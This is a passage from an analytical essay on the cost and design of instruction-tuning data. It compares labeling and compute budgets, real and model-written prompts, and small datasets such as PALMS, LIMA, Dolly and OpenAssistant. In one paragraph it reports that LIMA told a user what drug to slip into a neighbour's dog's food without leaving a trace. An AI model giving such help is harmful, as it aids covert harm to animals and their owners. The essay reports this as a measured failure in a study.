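Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labeling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of large data companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

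The same ratio for InstructGPT would be far lower. Dividing labelers' pay of $300,000 to $1 million by the roughly $4.7 million cost of training and then tuning GPT-3 gives 0.06 to 0.21. A ratio of 3.1 would mean labeling had become at least 14 times as expensive relative to computing.

Some of that increase comes from how Zhu and Kang measured it. They counted only the computing for final training runs, excluding earlier research and the cost of building data centers. But their labeling total includes everything the data companies sold, whether or not it went into a model on their list. They also missed labeling done by people whom developers hired directly.

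Including experiments and staff could reverse the result. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run used about $40 million of hardware and energy, and its whole development used $90 million of hardware. If the models of 2024 had the same ratio, computing for development cost about 2.25 times as much as the final runs. If hardware was again 47–64% of the total, then hardware, energy and staff together cost 3.5 to 4.8 times as much as the final runs. Labeling, at 3.1 times, would still be a large expense, but a little smaller than the rest of the budget, contrary to the claim that human data costs more than everything else.

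Zhu and Kang's growth figures are harder to accept. They report that labeling costs rose by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. They attribute much of the rise in labeling costs to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million. But that added only $99 million to a total that included about $870 million from Scale alone, so Mercor's growth could not have caused an 88-fold rise in the total. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a small, fast-growing company far too much weight. Zhu and Kang do not expect such growth to continue.

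Zhu and Kang's two examples of individual models assume a price of $100 per training example, their estimate of what a person would charge to make one. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples for its reinforcement learning. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000. These totals are not what the developers paid, and a developer can also get examples from another model.

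The price shows how much more demanding the work has become. Labor for InstructGPT cost $6 to $21 per demonstration or set of ranked answers. An example at $100 costs 5 to 16 times as much, and the experts' answers in the Mercor project cost about $200 each. Experts are expensive, and a model that already writes competent summaries can learn little from a person who writes them at the same level.

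Data companies' revenue is better evidence of what developers choose to buy than of how much slower they would progress without it. A developer that stopped raising its labeling budget could still improve its data by filtering web text more carefully or by having models write problems with answers that software can check. Those costs would appear under research and computing. Training in one field can also improve a model's performance in another, which reduces the need for experts in every subject.

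### Unpaid writing in the base model

None of these estimates includes the text that GPT-3 originally learned from. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produced 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and 300 times as much for GPT-4.

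The same method gives a similar result for GPT-3, which trained on about 300 billion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is 225 billion words, or 125 million hours of typing. At $3.85 an hour, the typing would cost about $480 million, roughly 100 times Li's estimate for the training run. The estimated time people spent writing GPT-3's training text is more than 6,000 times the hours OpenAI's labelers spent on InstructGPT.

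The real value may be much higher. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on its fifteenth edition, not counting printing. A critic could argue that people wrote most web text for their own reasons and would have written it anyway, so the cost of replacing it is a poor guide to what a developer should pay.

Kandpal and Raffel's argument concerns what developers owe writers. Their figures have little bearing on when instruction-following models could have appeared, because OpenAI had already collected the text for GPT-3 and paid almost nothing for it. The figures do affect the comparison between the three kinds of instruction data, because whether a project used templates, volunteers or paid labelers, its new labor was tiny compared with the unpaid labor of writing the text used to train its base model.

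## Whether training on real user prompts made models better

Paying people to write prompts is cheap, so a lack of customers could have held another group back only if a model learned something from customers' prompts that it would not have learned from commissioned ones. A comparison OpenAI published in January 2022 seems at first to show that it did.

### InstructGPT against models trained on FLAN and T0 data

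OpenAI trained copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the academic data behind FLAN and T0. To make the comparison fair, it kept the version from each training run that its own reward model scored highest. Labelers then compared these models' answers to customers' prompts with InstructGPT's. OpenAI reported that the labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers, and concluded that the FLAN and T0 data was "not fully representative" of how people use language models.

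All the models started from GPT-3, so a difference in base models cannot explain this result. But the models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI's conclusion is narrower than the claim that training on real user prompts makes models better.

Labelers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT's demonstrations, so OpenAI was largely comparing academic data with data made for an assistant, regardless of whether the prompts came from labelers or users.

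The datasets also differed in their answers. One-word answers are common in the FLAN and T0 data, and a model trained on them will probably write a poor advertisement, even if some of its training prompts came from real users.

InstructGPT was also trained on labelers' preferences through reinforcement learning, while the FLAN and T0 copies had only supervised training. According to Andresen's summary of Long Ouyang's talk, RLHF improved GPT-3 considerably more than training on demonstrations alone. Labelers also judged the comparison between InstructGPT and the two copies.

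The test prompts came from the same product as the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI kept the test users' own requests out of training, but the training data could still include one developer's requests for product descriptions while the test included another developer's very similar requests.

### The opposite result on academic tasks

Three months later, Wang and colleagues published a test in which their model Tk-Instruct, trained on academic data, did best. On 119 held-out English tasks, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, InstructGPT 52.1 and the original GPT-3 45.0, although InstructGPT had 16 times as many parameters as Tk-Instruct. Each model was given the task definition and two good examples before each question.

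The scores use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's output and the reference answer. If P is the share of the output that this series covers and R is the share of the reference, then

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference answer to the soccer question is "Yes". A model that answers "Yes" scores 100. A model that answers "Yes. If several males are playing soccer, some men are playing a sport" scores 14, although many people would prefer the longer answer. Only one of that answer's 13 words matches the reference, so P is 1/13 and R is 1.

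The use of ROUGE-L probably explains only part of why InstructGPT lost to Tk-Instruct. Wang's team also had crowdworkers compare several models' outputs with the reference answers, and their ratings followed the ROUGE-L scores almost exactly. Ouyang acknowledged in his talk that InstructGPT hedged when it should not have and handled yes-or-no questions poorly. Someone who needs a one-word label for each of 10,000 reviews would have good reason to choose Tk-Instruct.

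OpenAI had seen a similar trade-off in its own tests. Training GPT-3 only on customers' tasks made it worse at some academic ones, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training text removed most of the loss. Each model did well on requests like those in its training data, but neither comparison isolates the effect of getting prompts from real users.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

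A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on equal numbers of prompts. One copy would get prompts from people using a model for their own purposes, and the other would get prompts that people wrote on request. The same person or model would answer both sets, and the filtering and training would be the same. Both copies would then be tested on new prompts of both kinds, since testing on only one kind would favor the copy trained on it.

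In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues met the first condition. They trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets. To test the models on open-ended requests, they had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which LLaMA scored 42.3 before any tuning. The table shows seven of the datasets.

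| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Average answer, in tokens | Wins against Davinci-003 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2, an expanded FLAN | Researchers | Academic datasets | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Researchers and volunteers | Academic datasets | 39 | 4.2% | 49.7 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 |
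| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 |
| ShareGPT | Users | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

Of the twelve datasets, only ShareGPT contained real user prompts, and the model trained on it did best on open-ended requests. Models trained on the academic datasets did worst on those requests and best on the exam questions, much as in the comparison between InstructGPT and Tk-Instruct.

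The two Alpaca datasets have the same 52,002 prompts, but replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate by 41 points, which shows how much the answers matter. ShareGPT scored only about 7 points higher than GPT4-Alpaca, and ShareGPT also has longer answers and three times as many examples. Dolly and OpenAssistant scored 44 points apart, although neither used prompts from a product's customers.

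Short answers may also be much of the reason models trained on the academic datasets did poorly on open-ended requests. Two other datasets in the study, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, contain varied instructions written by OpenAI models, but their answers average less than 30 tokens. Models trained on them won only 5.0% and 8.4% of comparisons.

GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, which exaggerates these differences. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the number of different tokens in its answers. GPT-4 also rated a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-made data, but the larger model did better when 18 researchers and students judged whether each answer was acceptable.

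*Self-Instruct* (2022) describes an experiment closer to OpenAI's situation, because it used GPT-3 itself. The researchers trained GPT-3 on instructions it had generated, then tested it on 252 new instructions that they wrote with users' needs in mind. When answers with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, this model was only 5% behind InstructGPT-001, an early version of OpenAI's model. The test instructions may have been easier than users' actual requests, and two later InstructGPT versions performed impressively on the same test. Even so, GPT-3 came close to an early InstructGPT without any prompts from OpenAI's customers.

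### Real and model-written prompts with the same answering model

Several studies from 2025 each used a single model to answer both real and model-written prompts. The model-written prompts usually come from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then generates a plausible user message.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues compared Magpie's prompts with real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on equal numbers of each and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. With 49,052 prompts answered by Llama-3.1-405B, the model trained on real prompts scored 6.20 and the one trained on Magpie's scored 5.61. With 200,000 prompts answered by Google's Gemma-2-27B,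 the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Both gaps are several times the variation between repeated runs.

This is the best evidence that real prompts help, but it has weaknesses. Ma's team had a model score the answers to a pool of about 450,000 real prompts, and the smaller set contained only the top 11%. If Magpie's filter was less strict, the comparison favored the real prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M may also contain questions similar to those in common tests. Feuer and Hegde (2025) chose WildChat for *WILDCHAT-50M* partly because it had relatively little such overlap.

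Real prompts also did not give the best results with every base model. When Ma's team trained OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 6.49 with their best real-prompt dataset and 6.85 with a Magpie dataset. The Magpie dataset contained conversations with several turns, while the real-prompt dataset had only single questions. On the first turn alone, the model trained on real prompts scored higher, 7.50 to 7.16.

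Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, got a different result with prompts based on web pages. For some prompts, a model wrote a request to rewrite a page, such as by summarizing it or changing its style. For others, it wrote a question that the page would answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered 100,000 of these prompts, 100,000 from Magpie, and 100,000 sampled from existing datasets. Across four tests of instruction following, models trained on the web-based set averaged 33.7, compared with 30.0 for Magpie and 31.3 for the existing datasets.

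The existing datasets included both real conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat and model-written prompts, so 31.3 is not a score for real prompts alone. GPT-4o-mini could also use the web page to improve some of its answers to the web-based prompts, which it could not do for the other two sets.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *From Real to Synthetic*. A model read a web page, invented a person who might have a reason to ask for help with the subject, and wrote that person's prompt. From a page about genetic tests on thyroid samples, it imagined a medical researcher who wanted to design a better diagnostic tool. Llama-3-8B trained on a million such prompts scored 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a test that adjusts for answer length. The same base model scored 14.6 when trained on WildChat and 9.1 when trained on ShareGPT.

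Zhu's team compared datasets of different sizes, and WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the difference in scores may have little to do with prompts. In a smaller but more informative experiment, 100,000 prompts based on web pages and imagined users produced a score of 15.6. The score fell below 11 when a larger model wrote new prompts only by imitating real ones. The web pages and imagined users apparently supplied something the model did not learn from a few real examples.

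The scores for real conversations varied widely too. A dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, scored only 5.2, about the same as the 4.5 for prompts and answers written by OpenAssistant's volunteers. Whether prompts came from real use is therefore a poor guide to how useful a dataset will be.

The choice of answering model can make a larger difference than the source of the prompts. Feuer and Hegde had different models answer the same WildChat prompts, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each. AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 13.4 with answers by Cohere's Command R+ to 41.0 with answers by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Jiang and colleagues used one answering model and changed the source of the prompts, which moved the score on that test only from 30.4 to 34.4. On MT-Bench, the two effects were closer in size. Scores ranged from 6.0 to 6.9 across the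 six answering models Feuer and Hegde compared, only slightly wider than the gaps Ma's team found between real and model-written prompts.

Real queries can also be used to make synthetic data. *FineInstructions* reports that models trained from the start on instructions built from users' queries gave better free-form responses than models given the same amount of ordinary pretraining. The experiment changed both the format of the training text and the source of the questions, so it cannot show how much the users' queries contributed.

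None of these synthetic methods was available to OpenAI in 2020. A chat model can imitate a user because its developers have already trained it to converse with one. OpenAI's practical alternative to using customers' prompts was to have people write new ones.

### Customers' variety or any variety

According to Andresen, Ouyang suspected that customers' varied uses explained InstructGPT's ability to do basic coding and follow instructions in languages other than English. Varied prompts from any source may have worked as well.

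There is good evidence that variety helps. Wang and colleagues found that a small T5 model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks. Researchers and volunteers supplied all of those tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that training on 50,000 web-based prompts and 50,000 from existing datasets gave an average score of 35.6, higher than training on 100,000 prompts from either source alone. The two sources probably covered different kinds of requests.

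Having many tasks is not enough by itself, however. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested whether their models could solve short programming problems within ten attempts. Untuned LLaMA solved 28.6%. Training on ShareGPT raised this to 34.1%, but training on the hundreds of tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions lowered it to 12.9%. Training on GPT4-Alpaca, whose prompts came from a model, raised it to 36.6%. Models could therefore improve at code without customers' prompts, although training on the academic tasks did not help.

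The evidence on other languages is less favorable to Ouyang's suggestion. On 35 held-out tasks that were not purely in English, InstructGPT had a ROUGE-L score of 52.8, compared with 51.3 for GPT-3 and 50.3 for copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt. A model trained on multilingual academic tasks scored 66.1. ROUGE-L would miss some improvements, such as a fuller answer to a question in French, but these scores give little sign that variety among English-speaking customers made InstructGPT much better in other languages. GPT-3 had already been pretrained on code and many languages, so InstructGPT may have needed only enough training on instructions to use what GPT-3 had learned.

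Labelers also contributed to the variety that Ouyang credited to customers. OpenAI had to train the model it deployed in January 2021 mainly on prompts written by labelers, yet customers found it useful enough to send it thousands of requests.

Customers' prompts may have been most valuable as a guide to what labelers should write. A random sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of requests for new text to within about five percentage points, and labelers could then have written more prompts of that kind. Unusual requests are harder to anticipate. A use that accounts for one prompt in a thousand would be missing from about two-thirds of such samples, but would appear about 31 times among the 31,144 customer prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning data.

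## How few and how cheap the examples could be

OpenAI used 14,378 demonstrations for InstructGPT, but in later experiments base models learned to answer questions from as few as 80 examples. When people wrote the examples, these experiments help to estimate what a small team could have done in 2020. Many of the cheap datasets of 2023 were instead generated by a model that already followed instructions, and no such model was available in 2020.

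### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI ran the most relevant experiment, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers because they wanted the model to handle subjects such as abuse, health and terrorism according to positions they had written down. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

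OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the size of its dataset as about 120 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words. One of the researchers first wrote the dataset's answers herself, and the tuned model's output was as poor as her samples. The team then hired a professional writer, whose answers ran from 40 to 340 words. At an assumed 250 to 500 words an hour, the writing would have taken 40 to 80 hours and cost $2,000 to $4,000 at $50 an hour.

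Evaluators from Surge AI rated how well each model's answers matched the intended positions. The tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, gained the most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training data. A control model trained on passages from books and Wikipedia improved less, so training on good prose does not fully explain the gain.

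A preliminary trial gives a better idea of how many examples GPT-3 needed to answer a question at all. Solaiman and Dennison tuned the largest model on increasing numbers of answers they had written themselves. The model's punctuation, its success at answering the question, and how closely its answers matched the training answers in length mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. A few people at OpenAI could have written that many in a week in 2020. However, the trial covered only questions, and OpenAI left open in its post how well the method would work on real-world prompts.

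Solaiman and Dennison call the process relatively low-cost, while *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says it takes a lot of labor, time and money. Checking the models may have taken more work than writing the data. Three people rated each of 120 outputs per model, and there were 24 models, with an original, a tuned and a control version in each of eight sizes. If the evaluators covered them all, they made 8,640 ratings, or 108 for every training example. A team that wanted only one working model could have managed with far fewer ratings.

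### A thousand examples for LLaMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) covered a much wider range of requests with 1,000 examples. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from material people had posted online: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted the remaining 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

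Most of the reused answers needed little new labor. Software picked highly rated Stack Exchange answers and dropped any that were too short, too long or written in the first person. The titles of wikiHow articles became the prompts. The team chose the Reddit pieces by hand, because popular posts there are often jokes.

The 200 new answers averaged 334 tokens each, about 50,000 words in total. At the writing speeds assumed for PALMS, they would have taken 100 to 200 hours to write and cost $3,000 to $33,000 at $30 to $165 an hour. Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit were all available in 2020, so a small team could have assembled a very similar dataset then.

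Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as Davinci-003's 65% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of its base model that the team had tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

The test somewhat favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts and some of the training prompts, and although they split into two groups to do so, the groups were in close contact. LLaMA was also a newer base model than GPT-3, and GPT-3 might have needed more examples to do as well.

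Zhou and colleagues used a smaller LLaMA model to study which properties of the data mattered. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples made no clear difference. In the experiments on Super-NaturalInstructions, extra instances of a task also soon stopped helping.

Leaving out a kind of example could matter much more. LIMA's training data at first contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed to follow a prompt within three turns in 6 of 10 test conversations. After the team added 30 conversations to the data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

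### Datasets from employees and volunteers

Databricks collected its roughly 15,000 examples through a contest among its 5,000 employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that employees also improved one another's work. The company told them not to use generative AI or anything from the web except Wikipedia passages for some tasks.

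Databricks did not publish how many hours the writing took. The answers were short, so 5 to 15 minutes per example is a reasonable guess, which gives 1,250 to 3,750 hours. If all 5,000 employees had taken part, they would have spent at most 45 minutes each on average. The *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* dates the writing to March and April 2023, and the model came out on April 12, so the collection took at most six weeks.

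The resulting model, Dolly 2.0, was much less capable than InstructGPT. Databricks tuned Pythia-12B, an open base model with 12 billion parameters, and reported that the result followed instructions surprisingly well. But it struggled with programming, mathematics, factual accuracy and lists of a requested length.

OpenAssistant needed far more labor. The German nonprofit LAION started the project in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, such as writing messages, rating them and ranking replies. If each task took an average of one to three minutes, the total would be 10,000 to 31,000 hours, a range that includes InstructGPT's 20,000.

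Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the website had to choose among them by lottery, and more than 52,000 prompts never received a reply. Answering was harder and often required research, so the site awarded more points for it. Some volunteers may have pasted in machine-written text, in which case less of the dataset is human-written than it appears.

| Dataset | Size | Estimated new labor | Base model | Result |
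|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALMS | 80 answers | 40–80 hours of writing | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | Answers closer to the intended positions |
| LIMA | 1,000 examples, 200 of them new | 100–200 hours of writing | LLaMA, 65 billion | As good as or better than Davinci-003 on 65% of prompts |
| Dolly 15k | About 15,000 examples | 1,250–3,750 hours | Pythia, 12 billion | Followed instructions, but weak on facts, mathematics and code |
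| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | 10,000–31,000 hours | Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon, 12–40 billion | Good conversation, but far behind ChatGPT on code |

In 2020, a team of five could have written as much as the PALMS or LIMA researchers did, and finished within a couple of weeks. It would have been harder to find as many volunteers as OpenAssistant had, because ChatGPT had not been released and the public had no reason yet to care about building an open alternative to it.

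### Examples written by a model

Machine-written data was cheaper still. Generating the *Self-Instruct* dataset cost about $600, and tuning GPT-3 on it cost $338. The resulting model came close to an early InstructGPT. GPT-3 wrote the data itself, starting from a small set of tasks written by people, so no instruction-following model was needed. OpenAI could have tried this in 2020 had it known the method, which appeared in December 2022. The $938 covers only OpenAI's charges, not the time researchers spent developing the method.

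Alpaca, a Stanford project from March 2023, could not have been built in 2020 because its 52,000 examples came from Davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The clear, polite lists in Davinci-003's answers reflected a style that labelers had demonstrated or preferred. Stanford paid only for the model's output, so Alpaca's generation cost excludes the labelers' earlier work and understates the cost of creating such data from scratch.

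Databricks reused Alpaca's data to train the first version of Dolly. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that tuning GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, on this data took 30 minutes on one machine. In VentureBeat's *Databricks debuts ChatGPT-like Dolly, a clone any enterprise can own*, Ghodsi put the requirements at $30, one server and three hours.

When prompted for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, Dolly wrote one, while the original GPT-J produced a made-up discussion among several people about Poe's career. Willison dates GPT-J's release to May 2021 in *Hello Dolly*, so a base model good enough to be trained to write such a letter had been freely available for almost two years when Dolly was released.

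OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to build competitors, so Databricks could not sell a product based on the first Dolly and asked its own employees for data instead. Their examples were not clearly better than the Alpaca examples used to train the first Dolly. On the average of seven standard tests, Dolly 2.0 scored 0.8 points above its base model, while the first Dolly scored 1.7 points above GPT-J. But most of these tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than how well a model follows instructions, and Alpaca had more than three times as many examples.

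### What a fixed budget buys

A small team also has to decide what kind of data to collect. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter tested different mixes of demonstrations and comparisons, with up to 20,000 examples in total. They mainly tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. To train on comparisons, they mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that raises the probability of preferred responses without a separate reward model.

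Demonstrations alone worked best below 1,000 examples. With more data, models improved when comparisons made up a larger share. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. About 30% of the prompts in InstructGPT's labeled data had demonstrations, so OpenAI's mix was close to the better of these two. But a team in 2020 with money for only a few hundred examples would have done best to collect only demonstrations, and it would not have needed to build a reward model.

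In this part of their study, Raghavendra and colleagues treated a demonstration and a comparison as costing the same. In WebGPT, a demonstration took 15 minutes and a comparison took 10, a difference that would favor spending a little more of the budget on comparisons.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested human-made comparisons against machine-made ones at equal cost. It priced each human-made comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and each machine-made one at 1 to 2 cents. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human-made comparisons or about 50,000 to 100,000 machine-made ones.

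The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. Most of the improvement from machine-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got slightly worse. On helpfulness, $1,000 of human data hardly changed the models. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 examples, the best human dataset overtook the machine-made data for two of the three models on helpfulness, but human data never caught up on summarization.

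These prices understate the cost of machine-made data because they exclude the labor behind the models that wrote and judged it. But $1.30 may be too low for careful human work. OpenAI's labor for InstructGPT cost $6 to $21 per demonstration or ranking, so 10,000 examples at that rate would cost $60,000 to $210,000.

The weak results from 769 human examples seem to contradict LIMA, which needed only 1,000. One likely reason is that Zhou's team hand-picked or filtered its answers for quality and a consistent style, while Banerjee's team used existing preference datasets and found that one popular source was much worse than another. Model size may also matter, since PALMS had its greatest effect on the largest GPT-3 model. A team in 2020 could have succeeded on a small budget, but only if it had chosen its examples well.

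### Abilities the base model already has

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a few hundred good examples could be enough, because they only have to show the model what an answer looks like.

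Hewitt's success with training on responses alone supports this view. Training on a single narrow task also worked. A model tuned only on requests for poetry could write a recipe when asked for one. It could not have learned about recipes from the poems, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

Newer studies suggest the hypothesis is only partly right. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often answered math problems with just a word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. Training it on 10,000 comparisons did little to fix this. When they spent a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first, accuracy rose substantially. That fits the hypothesis, since the demonstrations mainly taught a format that let the model use its existing ability. But scores kept rising as they added more demonstrations, which would be surprising if the model had only a format to learn.

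Fine-tuning on a small dataset can even weaken an ability the model already has. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B wrote summaries that an automated judge preferred to the reference 41% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 230 human examples lowered this to 20%. The model needed about 6,000 examples to recover and reached 53% with 12,000. A company with a working base model could get worse results from a small set of mediocre examples than from using no examples.

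### Good style and wrong answers

Models learn the style of a helpful answer more easily than they learn to be right. When Conover's team asked the first Dolly for five science fiction books, it produced a neat numbered list that included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. A version of Falcon trained on the top-ranked conversations from OpenAssistant's volunteers scored 1,192 on a measure of chat quality, above ChatGPT's 1,110, but it scored 9% on HumanEval, a programming test, where ChatGPT scored 72%. Falcon may have learned little programming in pretraining, and the volunteers' conversations did not make up for that.

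LIMA was also less reliable than its comparison with GPT-4 suggests. When the researchers checked 50 of its answers, half were excellent, but 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. Its training data included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. In one such prompt, a person complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food without leaving a trace, and LIMA recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

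People probably need to judge a model's own mistakes to make it more reliable, so a team needs a tuned model before it can collect those judgments. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's labelers ranked the outputs of the model they were improving. When Kilcher and colleagues used the volunteers' rankings for RLHF on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, its chat score rose from 979 to 1,068, but its programming score fell from 20% to 15%. RLHF helped them less consistently than it had helped OpenAI, and they suspected this was partly because the ranked replies came from volunteers rather than the model.

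## Ideas, computing power and priorities as other explanations for the delay

A few people could have written enough demonstrations in 2020 to make GPT-3 answer questions, and nearly all the academic datasets behind FLAN were free by then. The delay may therefore have had other causes. Researchers may not have known what to try, may have lacked large enough models, or may have been busy with other work.

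If the delay was due to a missing idea, instruction-following models should appear soon after someone supplies it. If it was due to a lack of computing power, they should appear once a large enough base model exists, and first at the organizations with the most chips. If it was due to priorities, there should be a period when an organization has everything it needs but does little with it.

### What researchers had published before GPT-3

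Researchers were putting many different tasks into one text format by 2018. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) treated ten tasks, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, as questions about a passage. A single network with no task-specific parts learned all ten and showed some ability to classify text in ways it had not been trained on. Google's T5 then handled every task by taking text as input and producing text as output. By May 2020, Daniel Khashabi and others had put 20 question-answering datasets into a single format.

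These projects left open whether a model could handle tasks unlike those it was trained on. Webson and colleagues explain in their paper on T0 that models trained on a single format usually could not cope with new wordings or with tasks that did not fit that format. A model that has learned from 20 question-answering datasets may do well on another one, but that doesn't show it could write a product description.

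Learning from human preferences was also an established idea. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others had used people's choices to train programs in simulated environments in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 2019, one task at a time. For story continuation, the model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more. For summarization, it received an article followed by "TL;DR:". Neither prompt contained a full instruction, because the training fixed what the model would do. Researchers in another 2019 project, which Ziegler's team cites, asked people what a dialogue system should have said and trained it on their replies, which is very close to collecting demonstrations.

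The main components therefore existed by the end of 2019, but nobody had yet published good evidence that training a model on some written instructions teaches it to follow others. The first results, from GPT-2 and the model trained on ZEST in late 2020, were discouraging.

Better evidence comes from the timing of several similar papers in 2021. Natural Instructions appeared in April. The same month brought a paper by Ruiqi Zhong and others that turned a range of datasets into yes-or-no questions, and CrossFit, which tested how well models generalize across tasks but gave them no written instructions. FLAN followed in September and T0 in October. The T0 team described FLAN as concurrent work, so it probably did not get the idea from FLAN. Groups that reach similar ideas within a few months are often responding to the same event. The obvious candidate is GPT-3, which had shown in 2020 that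 one model could do many tasks from a text prompt.

OpenAI put its first instruction-following model on the API in January 2021, before any of this favorable evidence appeared. A missing idea could explain why nobody built such a model in 2019, but it explains much less of the wait after June 2020, when OpenAI already had a proposal and a tested way of using human feedback.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in an interview after leaving the company that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, according to the summary *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*. He pointed out that one person wrote nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, and that it runs on one machine. But full hindsight would include everything researchers have since learned about pretraining, so his remark doesn't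 show how much difference instruction data alone would have made. A short program can also need a lot of computing power to produce a good model.

### How large a model has to be

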